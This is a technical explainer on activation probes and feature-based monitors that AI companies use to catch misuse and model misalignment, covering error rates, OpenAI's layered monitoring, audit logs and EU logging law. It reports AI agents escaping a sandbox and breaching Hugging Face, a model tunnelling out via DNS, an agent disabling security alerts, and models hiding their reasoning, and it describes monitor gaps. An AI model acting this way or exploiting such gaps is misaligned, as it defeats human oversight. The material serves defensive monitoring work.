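Few of the activation monitors that companies run in production use features, so few companies have watched features that could change after an update. The probes that Google and Anthropic described in January 2026 are dense. OpenAI's system, described in October 2026, starts with "activation probes", which press accounts call lightweight classifiers without mentioning indexed features. An update can still make a dense probe less accurate, but engineers then refit one set of weights instead of choosing new features to watch.

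The exception is the personal data detector that Goodfire built with Rakuten, which uses SAE features. Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a summary of an interview with two Goodfire employees, describes the detector as being used in production.

| Company | Kind of monitor | What it reads | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Dense probe on one middle layer | The user's prompt | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
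| Anthropic | Dense probe on all layers | The prompt and the reply | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | Probes, apparently dense | An agent's activations | Deception, unauthorised actions and similar behaviour |
| Rakuten, with Goodfire | SAE features and decision trees | Messages to Rakuten's AI agent | Personal data |

### A cheap screen and a costly reviewer

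Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use probes to screen traffic, and a language model then reads the cases that the probes flag or can't classify clearly. Goodfire staff told the podcast Latent Space that probes are practical because they add little delay and don't require a second large model. A two-stage system still needs the second model, but runs it on only a small share of the traffic.

Let D₁ and F₁ be the probe's detection rate and false-positive rate. Let D₂ and F₂ be the reviewer's rates on the cases that the probe passes to it. If the system raises an alarm only when both agree, then

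detection rate = D₁ × D₂

false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

cost per conversation = c₁ + s × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ the cost of a review and s the share of conversations that the probe flags.

In the earlier example of a service with one million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, a probe alone at a 1% false-positive rate caught 80 harmful conversations and raised 9,999 false alarms. If the company adds a reviewer and lowers the probe's threshold until it flags 95% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, the reviewer reads about 50,000 conversations. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, the system catches about 86 harmful conversations and raises 500 false alarms. If a review costs as much as serving the conversation, reviewing this 5% adds about 5% to the cost of the service, whereas reviewing everything would double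 it.

The probe's threshold depends on how many cases the company can review, because a false flag only adds a review, which the user never notices. A missed case is more serious because it never reaches the reviewer, so the combined detection rate can't exceed the probe's own rate, D₁, however good the reviewer is.

Another reason to screen with a dense probe is that feature monitors have tended to miss more on unfamiliar prompts, and a later stage can't catch what the first stage missed.

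The reviewer may wrongly flag more than 1% of the harmless conversations it reads, because these are the ones the probe has already flagged as harmful. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about security. In the example, a rate of 0.3% on the flagged conversations would produce 150 false alarms a day, and 14.1% would produce about 7,000. A company has to measure the reviewer on conversations that the probe has flagged, because its error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how the combined system performs.

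Certifying the combined system also takes more data. By the rule given earlier, an engineer needs 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5% budget for the probe with 95% confidence. Certifying the combined rate of 0.05% directly takes about 5,990, and the engineer has to run both stages on the cases that the probe flags.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and treats it as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model classifies prompts that score in between. This avoids reviewing obvious attacks, but the probe's highest-scoring false alarms also reach the user without review, so the upper threshold has to be as strict as it would be for a probe used alone.

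For these experiments, they chose the probe design that takes the highest weighted average over any ten tokens. On its own, it compares with Flash as follows.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
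| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as narratives | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, but about twice as many narrative and multi-turn attacks. The two make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Another probe from Kramár and colleagues had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. Only the smallest model, Flash Lite, did worse than their best probes, at 3.71%.

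The argument for the probe is its low cost, which the researchers put at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. When the system passed 8% of prompts to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either classifier alone. The researchers also report that combining the probe with Flash can outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Passing on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, so the two figures probably describe different settings, or the prompts passed on were shorter than average.

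The size of the improvement is uncertain. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues picked out the best threshold settings after plotting the results of many on the test data. They don't consider this selection a problem because they varied only one parameter. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually made the results worse, as the model's wrong answers began to replace correct ones from the probe.

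Flash was also a better reviewer than the larger Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimate favored Pro by leaving out its reasoning text. Eight other prompts for the language models produced no significant improvement.

All these figures come from test sets. Google now runs probes informed by this work in user-facing versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues don't report how often those probes raise an alarm on live traffic or how many alarms are correct. They also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

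### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's probe reads the reply as well as the prompt, so it can tell a refusal from a set of instructions, but it has to run throughout generation. A monitor that reads only the prompt can act before the model has written anything, but it has to predict whether the model will comply.

In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks and refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. A separate classifier took about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe. If such a classifier reviewed 1% of exchanges, it would use about 200 times as much computation as the probe uses on all of them. Nearly all of the computation spent on monitoring therefore depends on how many exchanges the probe sends to the classifier, and making the probe more efficient would save almost nothing.

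Anthropic's error rates look better than Google's, but the tasks differ. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes cyberattacks as harder to detect. Harmless security work closely resembles an attack, and Google's test prompts included many examples of it. The review also notes that both systems address misuse by people, not models that learn during training to evade a probe.

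### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI has a system that monitors the conduct of its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, describes the system's four layers and the human response that follows them. The table draws on the accounts in NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

| Layer | What does the work | Evidence it uses |
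|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's activations |
| 1 | A language model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, plus code it runs in an isolated environment |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work only | Network logs, other system records and earlier incidents |

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also sends the language-model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

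The sample is unlikely to catch any particular case that the probes miss, because each has only a 5% chance of being reviewed. It is more useful for estimating how many cases the probes miss. Each missed case found in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic. If the probes missed 40 cases in a month, the sample would contain two on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Finding none in a month would rule out 59 or more missed cases with 95% confidence, whatever the volume of traffic, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every case it reads. If both the probes and the reviewer miss a kind of misbehaviour, a larger sample won't reveal it.

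OpenAI does not use the probes on two important workloads: frontier reinforcement learning, in which it trains its most capable models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and the internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to save any reviewing. Instead, the more expensive language model checks these workloads directly, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

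OpenAI found that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. It acknowledges that part of this advantage came from optimising the monitoring prompt for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's account gives no numerical detection rates.

#### When an alarm reaches a person

Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that need someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox (the closed environment it is meant to stay in). The alignment investigator collects behaviour worth studying, even when it poses no immediate danger. A single threshold would suit the two badly because a researcher can tolerate many more false alarms than an engineer on call.

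The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every workload, and only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. The automated layers have not reduced false alarms enough to change this. OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

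A monitor can be right to flag an action even when the agent had no bad intent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, and it thought the instruction included monitoring notifications. A monitor should flag this, but a reviewer needs to read the conversation to understand why the agent did it.

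#### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

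The replay tested all the layers together, so it does not show whether the probes would have flagged the agents. It could have succeeded even if the probes had missed the agents entirely, provided the agents' activity fell into the random 5%. OpenAI also had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations in July, so the replay compares the new system with almost no monitoring. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it strengthened the system, which makes the replay an easier test than an unfamiliar attack. Diario TI points out that no one has published an independent validation.

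A real case from September gives better evidence of how quickly the monitors work. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the requests that look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in October, frontier reinforcement learning runs without the probes. If this run did too, the probes played no part in the detection.

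#### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

When a monitor flags a training attempt, OpenAI keeps the attempt in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged. OpenAI had earlier found that penalising a model for reasoning that reveals misconduct can teach it to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. Because the reward doesn't depend on the monitor, training can also continue during an investigation.

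Hidden reasoning is a particular problem for Layer 1, which reads what the agent writes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that plans to cheat, which is easier to monitor if it writes the plan down. OpenAI believes that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

A probe reads the model's activations, so it could in principle detect a plan that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. Neither press account gives evidence that OpenAI's probes do this. A reward that depended on the probe's score could also teach a model to change its activations, so the same precaution makes sense for probes.

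#### Monitoring customers' agents

A version of the system covers customers' use of tools with models that exceed the critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. This version doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. Where automatic intervention is available, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The monitor can have less context for customers whose agreements bar OpenAI from storing any of their data.

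OpenAI says that by November its monitoring covered its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. This coverage does not show how much misbehaviour the monitors catch. OpenAI cautions that they may miss some, and that its figures depend on which tasks the models encounter and which failures the monitors can detect.

### Outside checks and a seller's figures

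METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. They examined the version before the expansion and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has since closed. Diario TI reports that the two organisations describe the work as a pilot and note that OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential. This is the only outside test of a system described here. Google's and Anthropic's error rates come from papers by their own staff.

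Press reports from October 2026 give two sets of figures for monitors that Goodfire offers through Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses. In one set, the monitors catch 94% of cases and wrongly flag 8.7% of harmless ones. In the other, they catch 93% and wrongly flag 5.5%. Raising the threshold on a single monitor would lower both rates, but using a different model or test set could also produce this difference. The figures therefore don't show that the monitor improved.

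Whether either false-positive rate is acceptable depends on how common the behaviour is. Goodfire described reward-hacking monitors in September, which it calls probes and says can work in real time. If the Baseten monitors are these probes and half of a customer's coding attempts are hacks, 1,000 attempts would produce 470 correct alarms and about 44 false ones at the first pair of rates. If only 1% are hacks, they would produce about nine correct alarms and 86 false ones. The monitor would then be useful mainly for selecting attempts for a second reviewer to check.

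### Taking activations from a busy server

All of these monitors need activations from a server built to produce text quickly, which makes even simple arithmetic harder. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how engineers collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters. They wanted training data for an SAE, so they processed finished texts rather than live conversations. They modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models, and moved the activations in four steps.

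1. The graphics processor (GPU) copies each activation into a reserved part of its own memory. This is fast, and the model can continue while the other steps run.
2. The server adds a short note to a queue. The note says where the copy is, which text it came from and how to tell when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the main processor waits for the copy to finish, then moves it into ordinary memory set aside for fast transfers.
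4. Another thread sorts the activations by text, compresses them and writes them to disk.

A monitor has to sort tokens by request because the server combines tokens from unrelated requests into one long list to keep the GPUs busy. A monitor that assigns a token to the wrong request could raise an alarm on the wrong user. The server also splits long prompts into chunks and processes them separately, so a monitor has to carry its pooled score from one chunk to the next. It stores the highest score so far if it pools by maximum, or a running total and a count if it pools by mean.

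An attention probe looks harder, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to recalculate them. With the probe's vectors q and v from before, the monitor can keep two running sums:

N = Σ exp(q·x_t)(v·x_t)

D = Σ exp(q·x_t)

The score at any point is N/D. Each new token adds one term to each sum, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

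Kimi K2 is too large for one GPU, so Goodfire split its weights across eight. The engineers read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results for a layer, when the full activation was available.

#### Storage

The engineers saved data from only one layer, but three billion tokens still took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or about 11 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a service handling one million conversations a day, with 2,000 tokens each, would fill about 22 terabytes a day.

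A monitor can calculate its score on the GPU and then discard the activation. At four bytes per number, storing one score per token for the same service takes 8 gigabytes a day. Storing the strengths of fifty watched features takes 400 gigabytes a day, or much less if the monitor leaves out the zeros. But a reviewer who later wants to check a feature that wasn't watched will need the activation, so the company must either save it for flagged requests or run those requests through the model again.

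#### Delay

Goodfire's server processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs while it collected activations. Ten such machines could process the three billion tokens in six hours. Goodfire doesn't give the server's speed without the collection, so these figures don't show how much the collection slowed it.

Monitoring a reply as it is written also differs from reading a finished text. A server processes many tokens of a prompt at once but generates a reply one token at a time for each request. To save time, servers often record a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replay it for every generated token. Goodfire left out support for these recordings because it only needed to read finished texts, and notes that they make it difficult to capture activations only when certain conditions are met. A probe that runs the same calculation on every token should fit into a recording more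 easily. Goodfire's engineers later built live steering of Kimi K2 on the same server work, so they could at least change activations while the model was writing.

Moving activations off the GPU before scoring them can take longer than the probe's arithmetic, which is unlikely to be the main source of delay. GAVEL, the rule-based monitor described earlier, added less than 1% to its model's time per token. If the score arrives half a second late, a model that takes 32 milliseconds per token will have produced about 16 more tokens, and the user may already have read them. A company can hold back the text until the score arrives, which slows every reply, or accept that the alarm will sometimes come after the harmful words.

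## What the audit record holds and what a reviewer can learn from it

An alarm that comes too late to stop a reply is still useful if someone can check it afterwards. A reviewer needs to know which numbers triggered the alarm, which software produced them and what people did next. No company or standards body appears to have published a format for records of internal features, so the layout below is only an illustration.

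### One record, filled in

The example uses the earlier alarm in which three features, a constant and the reconstruction error added up to 1.5, against a threshold of 1.3. All the identifiers are fictional.

| Field | Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and time | 48,213; 14 September 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | To put events in order and notice gaps |
| Request | Request 7f3a, third turn | To find the text without copying it into the record |
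| Reason for the record | Alarm | To separate alarms from random samples |
| Model | Version 4.2, hash of the weights, 16-bit | To run the request again on the same model |
| SAE | Hash of the file, JumpReLU encoder | To give the index numbers a meaning |
| Place | Residual stream after layer 20, token 412 of 655 | To find the activation |
| Readout and baseline | Misuse probe, version 3; baseline zero | To know what the contributions add up to |
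| Feature 7,304 (A) | Strength 4.0, contribution +2.0 | To see what raised the score |
| Feature 22,951 (B) | Strength 1.5, contribution −0.6 | To see what lowered it |
| Feature 40,118 (C) | Strength 0, contribution 0 | To show that the monitor checked it |
| Constant | −0.2 | To complete the sum |
| Reconstruction error | +0.3 | To show how much no feature explains |
| Score and pooling rule | 1.5, highest token in the request | To compare with the threshold |
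| Threshold | Alarm above 1.3, August calibration set | To know which error rates apply |
| Action | System held the reply; reviewer 12 confirmed the alarm at 14:21 | To check that someone responded |

A reviewer can check that the entries add up to the score, here 2.0 − 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. If they didn't, the log would be missing a term or would have combined numbers from different versions.

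This record covers a single token because the monitor pools by maximum. If it took a mean, the record would need totals for the whole request, because each feature's contribution to the pooled score would be the mean of its contributions over all the tokens. For example, if feature A added 2.0 on one token of an eight-token request and nothing on the others, it would add 0.25 to the pooled score. A monitor that scores its watch list directly has no error term, but it could store an estimate of how badly the SAE fitted the token.

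The threshold needs its own version number because a certified false-alarm rate applies only to the monitor and traffic used in calibration. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and the runs that produce a model, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour to its source.

The action field is easy to neglect. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP instead expects a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles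 and poor oversight.

A full record may list a hundred features, too many for most people to read. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of finding hidden behaviour in models, shortens such lists for an AI auditor. Its tool reads layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards features that concern only syntax or other low-level patterns, along with any token whose features don't form a coherent group.

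Applying these filters to the stored record would be risky. They rank features by strength instead of contribution, and they remove the punctuation features that have exposed flaws in monitors' training data. Storing the whole list and filtering only what the reviewer sees first would be safer.

### Why an index needs its SAE

The number 7,304 identifies one row in one SAE's encoder. If an engineer retrains the SAE from different starting values, row 7,304 will probably respond to something unrelated, as the earlier Gemma comparison suggests.

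A name such as "layer 20 SAE, final" is too vague to prevent mix-ups. A better identifier is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. The company also has to keep the SAE file for as long as it keeps the records. It should store the version of the feature labels too, since a team may later reword a label that influenced a reviewer's decision.

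Even a complete record can't be compared directly with one from another model. A company that replaces its model and SAE can't tell from the feature index numbers whether this month's alarms have the same cause as last month's.

### Feature numbers that several models share

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to solve this problem by building an atlas with one set of features for many models.

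1. They run the same text through four reference models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.
2. One encoder reads the activations of all four and produces a single list of 65,536 feature strengths, z.
3. Each reference model has its own decoder, which turns z back into that model's activation.
4. To attach a new model, they run it and the reference models on the same text and fit only a new linear decoder D, so that the new model's activation is approximately Dz.

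A feature then has a different direction in each attached model but keeps the same index and label, so people need to interpret it only once. These index numbers apply only within one atlas. Wu and Che trained two atlases, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, and never compare index numbers between them.

An atlas fits a new model much worse than it fits the models it was trained on. The atlas left 35% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained when Mistral was one of the reference models, and 59% when Mistral was left out and attached afterwards. For Qwen, the unexplained share rose from 53% to 73%. Reconstruction error would therefore make up a large part of many contribution records.

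Wu and Che take Qwen's poor fit to measure how much it differs from the reference models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's version of them disturbed its next-token predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was outside the reference group as when it was inside. But the unexplained variance rose slightly more for Mistral than for Qwen, so part of the gap probably appears for any model whose activations the encoder doesn't take as input.

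To study what the atlas misses, the researchers trained a second SAE on the new model's reconstruction error. They tested the method by fine-tuning Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six runs, the feature for the hidden aim ranked first in the second SAE. On Mistral, the best related feature ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a shared dictionary for two models. Suppressing the six leading directions during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, though it could make the answers generic. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which prompts would reveal the aim and ranked features by comparing those prompts with harmless ones.

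The atlas is also seriously limited as a runtime monitor because the strengths in z come from the reference models, not from the model under review. Two new models that read the same text would get identical strengths, even if a developer had trained one of them to sabotage code. Wu and Che therefore treat an active atlas feature as evidence about the new model only when there is further support, for example that the feature has a substantial direction in the new model's decoder or that changing the feature alters the behaviour.

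Running four extra models on every token would also take far more compute than the monitors described so far. An atlas seems better suited to comparing models before release or investigating a few flagged requests. Any behaviour common to all the reference models would look normal in the atlas.

### Attribution records in Amazon SageMaker

Engineers have long had a simpler version of this kind of record for ordinary prediction models. Amazon's SageMaker can check whether a deployed model still relies on its inputs as it did on the training data. It measures this reliance with SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the prediction, and averages the results over many predictions.

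AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates the check with a hypothetical model for college admissions.

| Input | Attribution in training data | Attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

SageMaker sorts the inputs by their live attribution, then adds up their training attributions, giving less weight to lower places:

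DCG = Σ a(f_i) / log₂(i + 1)

Here f_i is the input in place i and a(f_i) is its attribution in the training data. Class rank now comes first and the SAT score last, so the sum is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715. The sum for the original order is 1.040. Dividing 0.715 by 1.040 gives a score of 0.69, which is below 0.90, so SageMaker raises an alert.

The score can miss large changes. It would be 0.93 and trigger no alert if only the SAT score and grade average swapped places, even though the model's most important input would have changed. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the live attributions, so they could all shrink to almost nothing without an alert if their order stayed the same.

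When a check fails, SageMaker writes an entry to a violations file. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* lists the entry's four fields: the label the model predicts, the attribution method, the type of check and a description. The entry doesn't name the inputs that changed, so an engineer has to look them up in the full analysis. One sample description reads "Feature attribution drift 0.7639720923277322 exceeds threshold 0.9", although the alert went off because the score was below 0.9. An audit record should therefore state whether scores above or below the threshold trigger the alarm.

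Input features are much easier to audit than internal ones. An SAT score still means the same thing after an engineer retrains the model, and anyone with the application can check it. To check feature 7,304, a reviewer needs the activation and the exact SAE, and the feature's label is only a hypothesis. SageMaker's attributions describe the prediction model's own output, while the contributions in the example record describe the monitor's score. SageMaker also compares whole batches of predictions, so a violation doesn't identify a suspicious application.

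A feature monitor could borrow the idea by comparing each feature's average contribution on live traffic with its average on the calibration set. A large change would suggest that the threshold may no longer be valid. Nobody appears to have tested this on SAE features. Amazon has stopped developing Model Monitor, the service that runs the original checks, and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026.

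### What a reviewer can learn from the alarms

Records are more useful in bulk, because a reviewer can group alarms by the feature that contributed most and read a few from each group. In the GPT-2 study of sentences about handing over objects, grouping alarms this way would quickly have shown that the leading feature was responding to the word "keys". An engineer could then remove the feature or lower its weight, and recalibrate the threshold.

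Reviewers can also estimate what share of alarms are real by checking a random sample. The earlier service, with one million conversations a day and a 1% false-positive rate, raises 10,079 alarms a day. If reviewers check 200 of these at random and find two real ones, they can estimate that about 1% of all the alarms are real, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%.

Reviewers also need a daily count of everything the monitor scored to turn this into a false-positive rate, so the log should include one. The accuracy of both estimates depends on the reviewers' judgments, which a confidently worded feature label could influence. A company can check for this by having some reviewers read the conversation before they see the record.

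### Cases the monitor did not flag

Reviewers cannot tell from alarms alone how many harmful conversations a monitor misses. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 harmful conversations and one that catches 80 of 8,000 could produce the same alarm records, so reviewers also need to read a sample of unflagged traffic, as OpenAI does with a random 5%.

Harmful conversations are so rare that reviewers who read a plain random sample spend most of their time on harmless ones. Reviewers can sample more heavily just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose they read 20% of the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores and 1% of the remaining 980,000, which is 11,800 in all. If they find three harmful conversations in the high-scoring group and none in the other, they count each of the three as five, because they read one in five of that group,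 and estimate that the monitor missed 15 harmful conversations.

Finding no missed cases in a 1% sample of the larger group is weak evidence that the group contains few, because the sample would have a 5% chance of containing none even if the group had about 300. If 80 alarms were real, the detection rate would be 84% if the monitor missed 15 cases and 20% if it missed 315. Reviewing more records or combining samples from many days would narrow this range.

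The correction works only if the log includes each case's probability of being sampled. The reason listed in a record from the high-scoring group would therefore be "random sample, 20%". The record should also contain the same feature readings as an alarm record. If reviewers find a stolen cloud key in a conversation where the credentials feature had a strength of zero, they can look for absorption or a missing feature.

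### Running a flagged request again

A reviewer can recompute the score from the stored contributions, but checking those contributions requires running the request through the model again. The reviewer has to feed in the recorded tokens, including the system prompt, any tool results and the model's original reply, because a newly generated reply would produce different activations. The record needs the tokens, not just the text, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

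The numbers may differ slightly even when the tokens are identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant figures, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is processing and how it divides the model among its processors.

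These differences rarely matter for a score of 1.5 against a threshold of 1.3, but a score of 1.301 might no longer raise an alarm. They can have a larger effect on single features. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a cut-off of 1.0 and adds half its strength to the score. It contributes about 0.5 at a strength of 1.01 and nothing at 0.99. If the alarm comes from a dense probe and the SAE is used only to explain it, the score barely changes because the missing 0.5 becomes part of the reconstruction error. If the monitor instead computes the score by adding up feature strengths, the score falls by about 0.5.

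An engineer can rerun a few hundred requests and compare the new scores with the recorded ones to see how much they usually differ. Reviewers can then ignore differences within that range and investigate larger ones. The rerun should use the same number format as the live model, because Duan found that rounding a model's weights can degrade many of its features.

### Detecting changes to the log

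A log is weak evidence if the people or agents it concerns can edit it. An agent with access to the log server could delete records of its own actions, and so could an employee who had ignored an alarm.

Engineers can make edits detectable by linking the records with hashes. Each new hash covers the latest record and the previous hash:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

If someone later changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controls the whole system could recalculate all those hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. An attacker can still alter records written since the last handover without detection, but if the company sends a hash every hour, that is at most an hour's records.

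The hash chain shows that the records haven't changed since the company handed over the hash, but not that the monitor was running, that its readings were right or that it recorded every alarm. A reviewer can look for periods when the monitor was off by comparing the log with the server's separate count of requests.

### Storage and personal data

Storing contributions takes little space. Each feature's index, strength and contribution take about 12 bytes, so a hundred features take 1.2 kilobytes per token. For the 10,079 daily alarms, that is 12 megabytes a day for one token per alarm, or 24 gigabytes for all 2,000 tokens of each conversation. Full activations from one layer, at the 11 kilobytes per token that Goodfire needed for Kimi K2, would take about 220 gigabytes a day and 40 terabytes over six months. The tokens take only about 80 megabytes a day. Keeping them and rerunning the few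 requests that need more study therefore takes much less storage, but it works only while the company keeps the old model.

Stored activations and features can be as sensitive as the conversation itself. Rakuten's monitor uses features to find names and phone numbers, and a record that links a user to an active feature for a medical condition could reveal something about that person's health. The feature may also activate by mistake, which would leave a false suspicion on file. Removing the user's name isn't enough if the request number can be traced to the account. Companies should restrict access to the records and delete them on a schedule, as they would with the conversation text.

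Removing a record from the hash chain breaks the link, but the company can delete a record's contents and leave the chain intact if it stores the contents separately and links only their hashes. Someone might still work out a short record from its hash by trying every likely entry until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the company deletes the number along with the contents.

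### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A general chat assistant doesn't count as high-risk merely because it runs on a powerful model.

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, the records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation.
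- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop or sell the systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must also monitor the system's operation, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

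None of these articles requires a company to log internal activations, features or contribution scores. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These fields include the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention tamper protection. If a provider builds a feature monitor into a high-risk system, its alarms would probably count as events worth logging, but recording the time, score and response might well be enough.

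A deployer that uses a model on another company's server usually cannot access the model's activations. Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control, so any feature records would stay with the company that runs the model.

Other laws, particularly on data protection, take precedence over the six-month minimum. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the minimum as a baseline for companies' retention schedules. A company that keeps feature records for longer, or keeps records the Act doesn't require, still needs a justification under data protection law for any personal data in them.

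These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026 postponed them without changing the three articles. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
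| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. For some Annex I products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other product laws give at least equal protection.

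The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The amendment also lets it order the operators of those systems to keep all the data it considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order could cover activation records that a company already has, but the provision doesn't mention producing new kinds of data.

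More detailed rules may come from technical standards. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, that includes requirements for logging under the Act. It distinguishes changes inside a system from changes in its users or environment, but the examples of internal changes are sensor values, performance and data, not activations. The draft refers to an international standard that ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page lists as in final production. That standard includes an information model for logging events, which could give companies a common structure that they could extend with fields for features.
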